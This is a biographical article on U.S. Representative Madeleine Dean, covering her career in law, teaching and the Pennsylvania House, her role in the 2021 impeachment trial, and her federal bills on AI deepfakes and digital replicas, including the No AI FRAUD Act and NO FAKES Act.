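# Madeleine Dean: career in law, teaching, the Pennsylvania House and Congress, and her bills on AI deepfakes

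## Lawyer, teacher and state legislator, to 2018

Madeleine Dean is a Democrat who has represented Pennsylvania's 4th congressional district since January 2019. The district covers almost all of Montgomery County, in the suburbs north of Philadelphia, and part of neighboring Berks County. Her role in debates on AI concerns deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or recordings, made or altered by AI, that show a person saying or doing something they did not. Since January 2024 she and María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, have led House bills that would give every person a federal right over AI copies of their voice and likeness. The bills call such a copy a "digital replica", meaning a realistic computer-made copy of an identifiable person's voice or visual likeness. Dean's earlier career had little to do with technology. She was a lawyer, then taught writing at a university for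 about ten years, then served for six and a half years in the Pennsylvania House of Representatives, the lower chamber of the state legislature.

### Education and legal practice

Dean was born in June 1959 and grew up in Glenside, a Philadelphia suburb, as the youngest of seven children. She won her first election at 18, for committee person, a party post that represents a single voting precinct. A friend's parents had suggested that she run. In WHYY's *Path of service that began at 18 leads Madeleine Dean to halls of Congress*, an interview from the week before she entered Congress, she recalled agreeing without knowing what a committee person was, then carrying a small brochure door to door. She first volunteered on a campaign for Joe Hoeffel, a Democrat who then held the state House seat she later won. She met her future husband, Patrick "PJ" Cunnane, a committeeman at 19, on that campaign.

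Dean finished Abington High School in 1977, attended the local community college, and graduated magna cum laude in English from La Salle University in Philadelphia in 1981. She earned a law degree from Widener University's Delaware Law School in 1984 and became an associate at A. Harold Datz P.C. that year, according to the Pennsylvania House of Representatives Archives. She also worked for the Philadelphia Trial Lawyers Association, where she rose to executive director.

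Dean then opened a practice in Glenside with two other women, which the archives list as Dean Homicki & DeVita, a general law practice. She was also in-house counsel to the Cunnane Bicycle Company, her husband's family business. Of these posts, only the job at Datz has firm dates. *Meet Madeleine*, from her campaign, places the Glenside practice in the years when she was starting a family; she and her husband have three sons. None of her biographies mentions work in copyright, privacy or media law, the fields closest to her later bills on AI.

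### Ten years at La Salle

In 2001 Dean returned to La Salle as an assistant professor of English. She taught composition, persuasive writing and rhetoric, business writing, legal writing and ethics. She also wrote opinion pieces during this period for *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, the *Philadelphia Daily News* and other papers.

Sources differ on when she stopped teaching. Voteview's *DEAN, Madeleine (1959-)*, which reproduces her entry in the official directory of members of Congress, gives 2012, and the Catt Center's *Madeleine Dean*, a profile from Iowa State University, lists 11 years of teaching. The state House archives and the Office of Rep. Madeleine Dean both give 2011, and her campaign's figure of ten years is consistent with that date. The earlier date is better because it comes from two official biographies and is also the year she first ran for township office.

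Dean has credited the classroom and the family dinner table, more than the law, with preparing her for politics. She told WHYY that seven siblings with different ideals under one roof had to look for compromises. As a teacher, she told her students to "prize your words" and warned them against winning a point with histrionic or untrue claims. She said she followed the same rule in the state House, where she once corrected the record after getting a fact wrong in a floor speech, though colleagues told her the slip was too small to matter. She did not say which fact it was. An aide had told the interviewer much the same about her, but neither Dean nor the aide is a neutral source.

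While teaching, Dean also saw problems that she later tried to address through legislation. Some of her students commuted to campus and held jobs, and could not keep up with their coursework as well. She told the online magazine Merion West that she had watched college become harder to afford. In a 2018 campaign interview with Bamford, in *Madeleine Dean in her own words*, she said that as a La Salle teacher she had worried about the number of guns in Philadelphia's neighborhoods. She said she had cared about the issue her whole adult life and had taken her sons to the Million Mom March, a demonstration against gun violence.

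### From Abington Township to Harrisburg

With her children grown, Dean studied politics and public service at the University of Pennsylvania's Fels Institute of Government. In 2011 she was elected commissioner for Ward 7 of Abington Township, which includes part of Glenside. She held the post only briefly. Josh Shapiro, now Pennsylvania's governor, had represented the area in the state House since 2005. He resigned mid-term to become a Montgomery County commissioner, leaving the 153rd district seat vacant.

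In the special election to fill the vacancy, on April 24, 2012, Dean beat the Republican, Nicholas Mattiacci, by 5,206 votes to 4,009, or about 56% to 44%. She took her seat on May 8. Republicans had held the district for the twenty years before Shapiro, so a Democratic win was not assured, but Dean soon held the seat comfortably. She beat Mattiacci again that November with 64% of the vote, in an election where more than three times as many people voted. She ran unopposed in 2014 and won with 66% in 2016.

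### Committees and the limits of a minority

Republicans controlled the Pennsylvania House throughout Dean's time there. The majority party chairs the committees and decides which bills come to a vote, so a Democrat who wanted to pass legislation usually needed a Republican partner or a Republican bill to support.

Dean sat on the Appropriations, Judiciary, State Government, Urban Affairs and Finance committees, and in 2012 she joined a select committee on property tax reform. *House Bills, 940-1599*, from the Pennsylvania House of Representatives Archives, lists her as the Democrats' vice chair on Finance during the 2015–2016 session. She told Bamford that the state's corporate income tax was too high and discouraged businesses from coming. She had also suggested that, in years when the budget fell short, the state lower the sales tax to encourage spending and raise the income tax by a tenth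 or a quarter of a percentage point.

On the Appropriations Committee, Dean focused mainly on school funding. She said Pennsylvania ranked near the bottom of the states on the gap between its spending on poor and wealthy children. She wanted more money for schools and a fairer division of it.

Dean's most ambitious proposal was a constitutional amendment, written with the Republican Bryan Cutler, to appoint the judges of Pennsylvania's three statewide appellate courts through merit selection. The state chooses these judges in partisan elections. Pennsylvania House Republicans' *Cutler and Dean Introduce Bill to Appoint Judges to Three Statewide Courts* describes the 13-member nominating commission proposed in Dean and Cutler's House Bill 1336. The governor would appoint five members, no more than three of them from one party and no two from the same county. The leaders of the four party caucuses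 in the legislature would choose two each, and half of those eight would be lawyers. State employees, public officials and party officials could not serve.

Cutler argued that elections reward name recognition and fundraising, which reveal little about a candidate's fitness to judge. The drawback of his plan was that voters would lose their direct choice of judges. They would have had to consent to this, because the amendment had to pass the legislature in two consecutive sessions and then win a public referendum, which it never reached. The state House's Judiciary Committee approved the plan with votes from both parties on October 20, 2015, according to Pennsylvania House Republicans' *Cutler Bill to Remove Judges from the Partisan Election Process* (2015). It did so again on May 10, 2017, according to Pennsylvania House Republicans' *Cutler Bill to Increase Public Confidence with the Courts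 Passes Committee* (2017). After Dean had left the state House, and with Cutler by then leading the House Republicans, WHYY found that more of his members preferred a rival plan, which would keep judicial elections but hold them by region.

### Guns and the PA SAFE Caucus

Dean is better known in Pennsylvania for her work on gun violence. She and Dan Frankel, a Democrat from Pittsburgh, founded the PA SAFE Caucus, a group of legislators and advocates who draft and promote gun-safety bills. Her congressional office describes the founding as following the Sandy Hook school shooting in Connecticut in December 2012, though the caucus did not announce its formation until March 2016. Dean explained to Bamford that Congress would not act and that Pennsylvania could lead. She also said she had no interest in changing the Second Amendment or taking legal guns from responsible owners. The caucus outlasted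 her time in Harrisburg, and Giffords, a national gun-safety organization that endorsed Dean, describes it as still active.

The caucus had its clearest success in Dean's last months as a state legislator. The legislature passed a bill that requires people under a Protection from Abuse order, a court order that protects victims of domestic violence, to give up their guns. Governor Tom Wolf, a Democrat, signed it in October 2018. Dean credited the caucus, but Republicans controlled the legislature, so the bill also needed Republican votes.

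A bill under her own name did less well. In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used rifles fitted with bump stocks to kill dozens of people at a concert. Bump stocks use a rifle's recoil to bump the trigger repeatedly against the shooter's finger, so a semi-automatic weapon fires almost as fast as a machine gun. Within weeks Dean and Dominic Costa, another Democrat, proposed a state ban on the devices. Dean sounded hopeful in a news report that FOAC, a gun-rights group, republished. She had heard that the National Rifle Association was not opposed, and some Republican colleagues had reacted well.

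Her House Bill 1872 would have added "multiburst trigger activators", the general name for such devices, to the state's list of offensive weapons. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee on October 23, 2017, and was still there the following year when Pennsylvania House Democrats compiled a list of pending gun bills. By then, a Republican member had introduced a similar ban.

Addiction was another priority for Dean, and a personal one. In 2018 she argued for treating it as a disease, outside the criminal justice system, and for decriminalizing marijuana possession. She and her son Harry later published *Under Our Roof* (2021), a book about his addiction and recovery.

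### Campus sexual assault, and the question of technology

Wolf announced a package of six bills as part of a state campaign against sexual assault in schools and colleges. Dean and State Senator Judy Schwank sponsored one of them. The Pitt News, the University of Pittsburgh's student newspaper, reported that the bill would have required every college in Pennsylvania to grant amnesty from drug and alcohol offenses to students who reported a sexual assault. Students who were drinking under age when an assault happened may otherwise keep quiet for fear of punishment. Dean compared the measure to a Good Samaritan law and wanted it to cover witnesses as well as victims. Some universities, including Pittsburgh, already had such a policy.

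Another bill in the package, House Bill 1756, came closer to technology than any of Dean's other known state measures. It would have required colleges to set up online systems for reporting sexual harassment and sexual violence, with a penalty for those that failed to do so. Frankel was the lead sponsor, and Dean was listed second when the House sent the bill to the Education Committee in May 2018 (Pennsylvania House of Representatives, 2018). Amnesty for students who come forward and a requirement that colleges offer anonymous online reporting became law only in 2019 (Philadelphia Inquirer, *Wolf signs bill to strengthen student sexual assault reporting at Pa. colleges*, 2019), when Dean was already in Congress.

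None of Dean's known state bills concerns privacy, control over images of people, or AI. The last ones listed under her name on Open States, a site that tracks state legislation, deal with sentencing guidelines, reports from oil and gas wells, and identification for people who buy ammunition. Her state work is therefore linked to her federal AI bills more by subject than by method. She was already concerned with sexual abuse, and sexually explicit deepfakes later became part of the case for federal legislation.

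### Statewide roles and departure

In October 2015 Wolf appointed Dean to the Pennsylvania Commission for Women, which advises the governor on policies that affect women and their families. She served until 2018. In January 2017 her Democratic colleagues elected her chair of the Southeast Delegation, a caucus of 22 House Democrats from nine counties in and around Philadelphia.

That November she entered the race for lieutenant governor. She dropped out in February 2018 to run for Congress and did not seek another term in the state House. She served there until November 30, and Ben Sanchez, also a Democrat, succeeded her in the 153rd district.

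## Election to Congress, the Judiciary Committee and the 2021 impeachment trial

### A new district in 2018

A court case opened Dean's route to Congress. In January 2018 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down the state's congressional map as a gerrymander, drawn to favor Republicans, and it issued its own map the next month. The 4th district had been a Republican seat around York and Gettysburg, in the south of the state, but the new map gave the number to Democratic-leaning suburbs of Philadelphia.

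Most of that territory had belonged to the old 13th district, represented by Brendan Boyle, a Democrat. The court had moved the part of Philadelphia where Boyle lived into the neighboring 2nd district, and he chose to run there, which left an open seat where Dean lived. She had been running for lieutenant governor against rivals who included the Democratic incumbent, Mike Stack. Within days she gave up that campaign and entered the race for Congress.

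She ran against Shira Goodman and Joe Hoeffel in the Democratic primary on May 15. Goodman had led CeaseFirePA, a gun-safety group, and gun safety was also Dean's best-known issue. Hoeffel, a former congressman, was the first candidate Dean had volunteered for, as a teenager. Dean won with 42,625 votes (72.6%) to Goodman's 9,645 and Hoeffel's 6,431. In November she beat Republican Dan David, a money manager, by 63.5% to 36.5%.

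Pennsylvania's US House delegation had been all male until four women, all Democrats, won seats that year: Dean, Mary Gay Scanlon, Chrissy Houlahan and Susan Wild.

### Committees

Dean was in the minority throughout her time in the Pennsylvania House, but Democrats won control of the US House in 2018, so she started there in the majority. In her first two terms, from 2019 to 2022, she sat on the Judiciary Committee and the Financial Services Committee, which covers banking, insurance and housing. A list of members from the Judiciary Committee includes her in 2019.

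The House Judiciary Committee has one of the broadest jurisdictions in Congress. Its *Activity Report of the Committee on the Judiciary* (2021) reproduces the House rule listing the 19 subjects it covers, including the federal courts, civil liberties, constitutional amendments, criminal law, immigration, antitrust, and patents, copyrights and trademarks. Impeachment is not on the list, but the House has traditionally sent it to the committee too.

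Most bills that reach the committee go no further. In Dean's first term, when her party controlled the committee, the House referred 1,412 House bills to it, and the committee sent 74, or about one in 19, back to the full House with a recommendation. These figures are a useful baseline for judging the progress of her later bills on AI, which went to the same committee under Republican control.

After Republicans took over the House in January 2023, Dean stayed on Judiciary and moved from Financial Services to Foreign Affairs. She also had a seat on Judiciary's Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, and the Internet. *Here are the Democratic Members of the House IP Subcommittee* (2023), published by the patent and copyright news site IPWatchdog, profiles Dean and the seven other Democrats whom Jerrold Nadler, the committee's senior Democrat, had named to the panel. Some had long records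 in the field, including Zoe Lofgren, who had worked on patent law for years, and Ted Lieu, who had a degree in computer science and had helped to create a small-claims tribunal for copyright disputes.

IPWatchdog credited Dean with only one piece of intellectual property work, a letter that she and 13 other members of Congress had sent to the US Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, about a proposal to waive international patent rules for COVID-19 treatments. The signers worried that a waiver would hurt American manufacturing and send jobs abroad. In signing the letter, Dean supported stronger protection for rights holders, as she later did with her deepfake bills. She was on the subcommittee when she and Salazar introduced the first of those bills in January 2024.

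Dean is no longer on the Judiciary Committee. *Rep. Madeleine Dean (PA-04)*, a profile by the liberal pro-Israel advocacy group J Street, lists her on the Appropriations and Foreign Affairs committees in her fourth term, which began in January 2025. Democratic Party rules usually keep members of Appropriations, which writes the annual spending bills, off other major committees. That is probably why she gave up Judiciary, though she kept her seat on Foreign Affairs. On that committee, she serves on the Oversight and Intelligence Subcommittee and is the senior Democrat on a task force on foreign arms sales.

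The move weakened Dean's position on AI legislation, because since 2025 she has been asking for action from a committee on which she has no vote. Meanwhile, her old subcommittee has added artificial intelligence to its name. By June 2026 it was the Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, Artificial Intelligence, and the Internet, according to House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin’s Opening Statement at Subcommittee Hearing on Protecting Creators* (2026).

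### The first impeachment, 2019

Under the Constitution, the House can impeach a president, or bring formal charges, by a simple majority. The Senate then holds a trial, and conviction requires two thirds of the senators present. In Dean's first year, the House opened an inquiry into whether Trump had withheld military aid to Ukraine to pressure its government to investigate Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate.

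The House Intelligence Committee questioned most of the witnesses. The Judiciary Committee had to decide whether the facts justified impeachment and write the charges. It heard from constitutional scholars on December 4, 2019, and from lawyers for the two committees on December 9. On December 11 it began debating two articles of impeachment, for abuse of power and obstruction of Congress, and on December 13 it approved both by 23 votes to 17. Dean and every other Democrat present voted for both.

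Dean therefore took part as a committee member, with one vote and a few minutes to speak in each round. The full House adopted both articles on December 18. Dean was not one of the seven impeachment managers, the House members who act as prosecutors in a Senate trial. The Senate acquitted Trump in February 2020.

### The charge in 2021

On January 6, 2021, Congress met to count the electoral votes that made Biden president. Trump spoke to supporters near the White House and told them to march to the Capitol. Many of them broke in and stopped the count for hours. Dean was in the House chamber when rioters reached its doors.

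On January 12, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi named Dean as one of nine impeachment managers. Jamie Raskin of Maryland led the team. All nine were lawyers, but Dean had been in Congress for only two years and had left legal practice long before. The House impeached Trump the next day by 232 votes to 197, with ten Republicans in favor.

Trump faced a single charge, incitement of insurrection. According to the article of impeachment, he had claimed for months that fraud had cost him the election, then made statements to the crowd on January 6 that encouraged the attack and made it foreseeable. The article quoted his warning that people who did not "fight like hell" would no longer have a country. It also cited his earlier efforts to overturn the result, in particular a phone call to Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger.

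Trump's term ended on January 20, before the trial began, so the Senate could no longer remove him. If it had convicted him, it could still have barred him from federal office in a second vote, by a simple majority.

### Dean's part of the case

The managers presented their evidence on February 10 and 11. They divided the story among themselves, and Dean spoke twice on the first day.

Dean first described the pressure Trump had put on state officials after the election. Courts had rejected nearly all of the lawsuits he and his allies brought. Dean described how he turned to people in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Georgia who ran the elections or could interfere with the results. The officials he telephoned included Bryan Cutler, by then speaker of the Pennsylvania House, who had earlier been Dean's Republican partner on the plan to appoint judges.

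The Georgia call was her best evidence because it was recorded. On January 2, four days before the riot, Trump told Raffensperger, "I just want to find 11,780 votes," one more than Biden's margin in the state. He also suggested that Raffensperger, a Republican, was taking a legal risk by refusing. Dean reminded the senators that election officials had received death threats and urged them not to become numb to what Trump had done.

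Senators could hear Trump make the request in his own voice, so they did not have to guess how a crowd had understood him. The call was strong evidence that he wanted to overturn the election, but weaker evidence that he had incited a riot, because he made the request to one official in private. The managers used it to establish his state of mind. In their account, he tried the courts and then the states, and summoned a crowd when both failed.

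In her second presentation, Dean addressed Trump's January 6 speech and argued that the attack would never have happened without him. She then described her own experience of the attack, including the banging on the doors of the House chamber, and her voice broke as she said that "the seat of our government was ransacked on our watch." It became one of the better-known moments of the trial. Unusually for a prosecutor, Dean was also giving what amounted to testimony. Her colleagues, too, were both prosecutors and witnesses, and most of the senators serving as jurors had fled the same mob.

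### The defense and the verdict

Bruce Castor, one of Trump's lawyers, came from Dean's home county, Montgomery County. A Republican, he had been its district attorney and then a county commissioner, serving for several years with Josh Shapiro, whose state House seat Dean had taken over. As the trial opened on February 9, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on Dean's and Castor's very different approaches to it.

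On the first day, the Senate took up the preliminary question of whether it could try a president who had left office. Castor spoke first for the defense. He conceded that the managers had presented their side well and that his team had changed its plans as a result. Senators of both parties criticized his speech, which was long and wandering. His colleague David Schoen argued more directly that the Constitution provides for the removal of a president, and Trump was now a private citizen. The managers replied that this reading would let a president escape judgment for anything done in the last weeks of a term. The Senate sided with the managers by 56 votes to 44.

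On February 12, Trump's lawyers responded to the evidence. They said that "fight" was an ordinary word in politics and played a long series of clips of Democrats using it. They pointed out that Trump had also told the crowd to march "peacefully and patriotically", and argued that the First Amendment protected his speech. They also said that the House had denied Trump due process by rushing the impeachment through without hearings.

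Castor argued that the managers had taken the word "find" in the Georgia call out of context, and that Trump had been asking Raffensperger to look into how Georgia had checked the signatures on mailed ballots. This is hard to reconcile with the recording, in which Trump did complain about signatures but asked for a number of votes based on the margin of his defeat.

On February 13 the Senate voted to allow witnesses, which could have lengthened the trial. The vote came after Jaime Herrera Beutler, a Republican congresswoman, described what she had heard about a call between Trump and the House Republican leader during the riot. The two sides then agreed to put her written statement into the record instead of calling witnesses, and the Senate voted on the verdict that afternoon.

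The Senate voted 57 to 43 to convict Trump, ten votes short of the 67 needed. Seven Republicans, including Pat Toomey of Pennsylvania, joined all 50 members of the Democratic caucus. No earlier presidential impeachment trial had drawn as many votes to convict from the president's own party.

The vote is a weaker measure of Dean's evidence than the numbers might suggest, because some Republicans gave a legal reason for acquitting that no recording or video could have addressed. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, voted to acquit and minutes later called Trump "practically and morally responsible" for the attack. He said the Senate had no power to convict a former president, and several other Republicans gave the same reason.

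### Guns, opioids and the 2024 task force

In Congress, Dean has continued to work on gun violence and opioids, the two causes for which she was best known in Harrisburg. She belongs to the House Democrats' task force on gun violence. In June 2022 she and every other House Democrat voted for the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, which tightened background checks on gun buyers under 21 and paid for state crisis programs. She also chairs the Bipartisan Fentanyl Prevention Caucus and is vice chair of a caucus on addiction treatment and recovery.

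Her committee work also includes foreign policy. She voted to support Israel after the Hamas attack of October 2023 and has called for a ceasefire in Gaza since February 2024. In July 2026 she voted for an amendment to end military aid to Israel.

On July 13, 2024, a gunman shot at Trump during a campaign rally in Butler, in western Pennsylvania, wounding him and killing a man in the crowd. The House set up a task force of seven Republicans and six Democrats to investigate, and on July 29 its leaders named Dean, who had prosecuted Trump three years earlier, as one of the Democrats. The task force later also investigated a second attempt to kill Trump, at his golf course in Florida that September. In its final report, which members backed unanimously in December 2024, the task force concluded that the Secret Service could have prevented the Butler shooting.

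### Later elections

Dean has won all five of her general elections by at least 18 percentage points.

| Year | Republican opponent | Votes for Dean | Dean's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Dan David | 211,524 | 63.5% |
| 2020 | Kathy Barnette | 264,637 | 59.5% |
| 2022 | Christian Nascimento | 224,799 | 61.3% |
| 2024 | David Winkler | 269,066 | 59.1% |
| 2026 | Aurora Stuski | 234,271 | 67.3% |

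The impeachment trial did not visibly hurt Dean with voters in her district. Her vote share rose slightly in 2022, the first election after the trial, although new boundaries that year extended the district further into Berks County. When she won again in 2024, Associated Press' *AP Race Call* (2024) described the seat as Democratic-leaning.

Dean's largest win came on November 3, 2026. She was unopposed in the primary, and her Republican opponent, a gemologist named Stuski, had raised $8,800 by the end of September against her $1.9 million. She won 67.3% of the vote to Stuski's 32.7%, though he carried the Berks County part of the district. Her share and the Democrats' share of the US House vote across Pennsylvania both rose about eight points from 2024, so little of her gain was specific to her. Four of the state's Republican congressmen lost their seats the same night. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's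 *Democrats win 4 GOP-held House districts as Pa. incumbents fall* (2026) reported that those four seats alone might give Democrats control of the House. Dean's fifth term begins in January 2027.

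## The first deepfake bills, 2024 and 2025

### A right that depends on the state

No federal law gives Americans a general right over the use of their voice or face. Many states recognize a right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their name, image or voice. This right grew out of privacy law in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. FIRE, a free-speech group, notes that it has traditionally applied only to plainly commercial uses, such as advertising and merchandise.

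Some states treat the right of publicity as property and others as purely personal, and some protect only their own residents. Section 230, a federal statute, shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post, but it has an exception for intellectual property law. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception covers a state right of publicity, and therefore about whether victims can use these state laws against platforms.

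The song "Heart on My Sleeve" became the standard example of the gap. It spread online in April 2023 with AI imitations of the singers Drake and The Weeknd, neither of whom had recorded it. Drake's side got it removed through notice and takedown, a copyright procedure in which a platform must remove material after a proper complaint or risk liability. The procedure worked only because the song contained a short sample of an earlier recording. Harvey Mason Jr., head of the Recording Academy, told a House subcommittee in February 2024 that without the sample, the procedure could not have been used (transcript in House Judiciary Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, 2024).

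Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the same hearing that the gap was smaller than it looked. She thought Drake could sue under federal trademark and false-endorsement law, and that teenagers whose faces appeared in fake pornography probably had good claims under state law. But her own experience suggests that victims with a right to sue may often have no quick way to get a fake taken down. When someone impersonated her online, she complained and nothing happened until she pointed out that she held the copyright in a photograph the impersonator was using. The platform then removed it immediately.

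### How Dean came to the subject

Dean explained her interest in AI at a subcommittee hearing on AI and copyright in May 2023. According to the U.S. House transcript, she told the witnesses that she had some "biases" because she had taught writing, held a copyright in the book she wrote with her son Harry, and had another son, Pat, who wrote for film and television.

She then asked whether any AI company was building its models with consent, credit and compensation for the people whose work it used. A photographer on the panel said a few companies were starting to adapt, but two musicians could not name one that was doing it properly. Dean did not ask about deepfakes, but Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had raised them just before her turn by playing part of "Heart on My Sleeve". Eight months later he was an original sponsor of her first bill with Salazar.

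Dean spoke as a co-author of that bill at the February 2024 hearing, held in Los Angeles during Grammys week. She said she had worked on the bill as a mother and grandmother who wanted to protect women and children from abusive deepfakes, and also as an author. The country singer Lainey Wilson testified that fake advertisements had shown her recommending weight-loss gummies, and that even people close to her had believed them. Dean told Wilson that "plagiarist" comes from a word for kidnapper, and that in a way part of Wilson had been kidnapped.

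Dean's seat on the subcommittee probably mattered too, since it put her in a series of hearings on AI and intellectual property during 2023, but she did not give it as a reason. She also did not mention her legal training at either hearing.

It is less clear how she came to work with Salazar, who was not on the Judiciary Committee, and their announcements of the bills do not explain it. Working with a Republican made political sense because Republicans controlled the House, and Dean had relied on Republican partners in Harrisburg for the same reason. In September 2024 she thanked Salazar for working with her on "common sense, common ground regulations", in a press release republished as Boston Global Forum's *Dean, Salazar Introduce Bill to Protect Americans from AI Deepfakes* (2024).

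### The No AI FRAUD Act

Salazar and Dean introduced the No AI FRAUD Act on January 10, 2024, with Moran, Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, and Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican. Morelle had helped expand New York's right of publicity. In *Salazar Introduces the No AI Fraud Act* (2024), from the Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar, the sponsors called state laws inconsistent and sometimes inadequate. Dean stressed that the bill was for all Americans, not only performers, and would help prevent harassment, bullying and abuse.

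U.S. Congress' *No AI FRAUD Act* (2024) begins with examples of harm, including the Drake imitation, a fake dental advertisement with Tom Hanks's face, and fake intimate images of high school girls in Westfield, New Jersey. The bill would have given every person a property right in their own voice and likeness. The owner could have sold all or part of that right, or left it to heirs. The right would have lasted for ten years after death, and could have continued for as long as the heirs or buyers kept using it commercially.

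Three kinds of conduct could lead to a lawsuit:

- offering the public a "personalized cloning service", meaning a tool whose primary purpose is to produce digital copies of particular, identified people;
- publishing or distributing a copy while knowing that the rights holder had not authorized it;
- knowingly helping someone else to do either of these things.

The person copied could sue, and so could anyone who had bought the right or held an exclusive license. A record company could also sue over copies of a musician under exclusive contract to it. The provider of a cloning service would owe at least $50,000 per violation, and someone who distributed a copy at least $5,000. If the victim's actual losses were higher, the defendant would owe those instead. Victims could also claim the defendant's profits, and courts could add punitive damages and legal fees. Labeling the copy as unauthorized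 would not be a defense.

The bill counted severe distress or a likelihood of deceiving the public as harm, so plaintiffs did not have to prove financial loss. Sexually explicit copies were harmful by definition. In other cases, a defendant who had caused only negligible harm would owe nothing. The sponsors also classed the bill as intellectual property law for the purposes of Section 230, so that platforms could not claim immunity under that section.

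The bill's First Amendment clause made free speech a defense and required courts to weigh the public's interest in seeing the material against the owner's interest in the voice or likeness. Judges could consider whether the use was commercial, whether the person was necessary to the work's main expressive purpose, and whether the use competed with the owner's own work. The bill had no outright exemption for news, parody or satire, so a comedian who made a fake recording of a politician could still be sued, though the comedian might well win.

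### The objections

Some critics thought the bill covered far too much. George Valases, on a George Washington University blog, objected to its definition of a "digital depiction", which covered any "replica, imitation, or approximation" of a person made or altered with digital technology. The copy did not have to be realistic or made with AI, so a political cartoon drawn on a tablet could arguably qualify. He suggested, less convincingly, that the definition of a cloning service might include a reader's phone. Few people would say that a phone's primary purpose is to copy particular, identified individuals.

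Christopher Mohr, whose trade association represents software and information companies, argued at the February hearing that a general right of identity lumps different harms together. He wanted Congress to identify the specific harm it meant to prevent, and he thought current law was adequate for now.

Rothman's main objection was that people could sell the right. She asked the subcommittee to imagine that Taylor Swift's first record label had acquired permanent rights to the young singer's voice. The label could release new AI songs in that voice, and could even sue Swift for singing. The bill required people to have a lawyer before agreeing to a new AI performance in an advertisement or creative work, unless a union contract governed the deal. Rothman replied that a lawyer does not give an unknown artist more bargaining power. She still called the bill's attempt to strengthen federal protection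 admirable in *House Hearing on AI Takes Seriously the Dangers of Transferring Rights* (Rothman, 2024).

Darrell Issa, the subcommittee's Republican chair, and Hank Johnson, its senior Democrat, shared her concern. Issa said nobody should be able to stop a living artist from working. Johnson feared companies would hide transfers of voice rights in the small print of consumer and employment contracts. Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, disagreed and asked whether people really own a voice they cannot sell. Moran also defended the freedom to make such contracts, but offered to work with Rothman on the wording.

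In reply, Dean said the sponsors had not meant to chill parody or satire, both of which she loved, and that she wanted to discuss how to protect the First Amendment, artists and the public together. But she did not want lawmakers to "turn a blind eye" because the subject was complicated. She entered into the record a report that more than 300 artists supported the bill, and later sent Rothman written questions. Her assurance about parody described the sponsors' intent, but a court would have had to apply the balancing test in the bill.

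The bill never left the House Judiciary Committee, according to LegiScan's *No AI FRAUD Act*.

### The move to the Senate's bill

A group of senators had meanwhile been working on their own proposal, the NO FAKES Act. Democrats Chris Coons and Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Thom Tillis formally introduced it in July 2024. On September 12, Salazar, Dean and their three original partners, joined by Adam Schiff of California, introduced a companion bill in the House. Its text was substantially identical to the Senate bill's, according to IP Update's *House Backs Senate With Its Own Proposed NO FAKES Act* (2024).

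Rothman (2024), in *House Introduces Its Companion Version of NO FAKES Act*, attributed the House sponsors' change of course to the Senate bill's wider support. The film studios, for example, had filed a statement for the February hearing that Piracy Monitor's *Artists, MPA testify to US House Judiciary AI hearing* presented as a warning against misguided regulation as well as deepfakes. In September the Motion Picture Association (2024) thanked Salazar and Dean for the new bill. A companion bill also has a practical advantage, because both chambers must pass the same text before it can become law.

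However, Issa, who chaired the subcommittee that handled the subject, was circulating a draft that took a different approach from Dean's. It would have added a narrower claim over digital replicas to the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. The House companion bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### The 2025 version

The sponsors tried again on April 9, 2025, introducing the *NO FAKES Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) as H.R. 2794 in the House and S. 1367 in the Senate. BillTrack50 lists 11 House sponsors, six Democrats and five Republicans. The bill was longer than the No AI FRAUD Act and more careful in most respects.

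| | No AI FRAUD Act, 2024 | NO FAKES Act, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the right while alive | Allowed | Not allowed; licenses only |
| Longest license | No limit | Ten years for adults, five for minors |
| Rights after death | Ten years, then as long as commercial use continued | Ten years, renewable up to 70 |
| Copies covered | Any digital imitation or approximation | "Highly realistic" digital replicas |
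| Platforms | No takedown procedure | Safe harbor for those that remove replicas after notice |
| Free speech | Balancing by a court | Listed exclusions, including news and satire |

The license limits addressed much of Rothman's objection. An adult's license had to be in writing and describe the intended uses of the replica in reasonably specific terms. A minor's license also needed a court's approval and ended when the minor turned 18, even if five years had not passed. Union contracts that dealt with digital replicas could set other terms. A film or other work made under a valid license could stay in circulation after the license expired. The limits still allowed a record company to demand an exclusive ten-year license from a new singer and to ask for another one later.

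After a person's death, the right could pass to heirs, who could sell it. It lasted ten years, and the owner could renew it for five years at a time by showing authorized public use of the voice or likeness in the last two years of the term and filing a notice with the Copyright Office. The maximum was 70 years, as long as copyright lasts after an author's death.

The new exclusions covered news, documentaries, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, but not sexually explicit replicas. They added to the bill the protection for parody that Dean had promised at the hearing, although a court would still have to decide what counted as satire.

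The biggest addition was the safe harbor, which would protect platforms from liability if they met certain conditions. After a proper complaint, a platform would have to remove the replica as soon as technically and practically feasible. Sites built around users' uploads would also have to block later uploads of the same file, identified by a digital fingerprint. Someone who knowingly sent a false complaint would owe at least $25,000. A platform that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 for a single work. An individual who posted a replica would owe at least $5,000.

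These terms help explain why technology companies supported the bill. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had endorsed the 2024 version. YouTube endorsed the bill in April 2025 and joined Dean, Salazar and the senators at a Washington press conference that the Recording Academy hosted for its annual lobbying day. Under the 2025 text, a company would be liable for offering an AI tool only if the tool was primarily designed to make unauthorized replicas of specific people, had little other commercial use, or was marketed for that purpose. Companies offering general-purpose chatbots or video generators would usually not be liable. The bill also gave YouTube a clear procedure to follow, and YouTube already used fingerprints to find copyrighted material. Smaller sites would have had to build or buy a fingerprinting system.

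### Other votes and statements on AI

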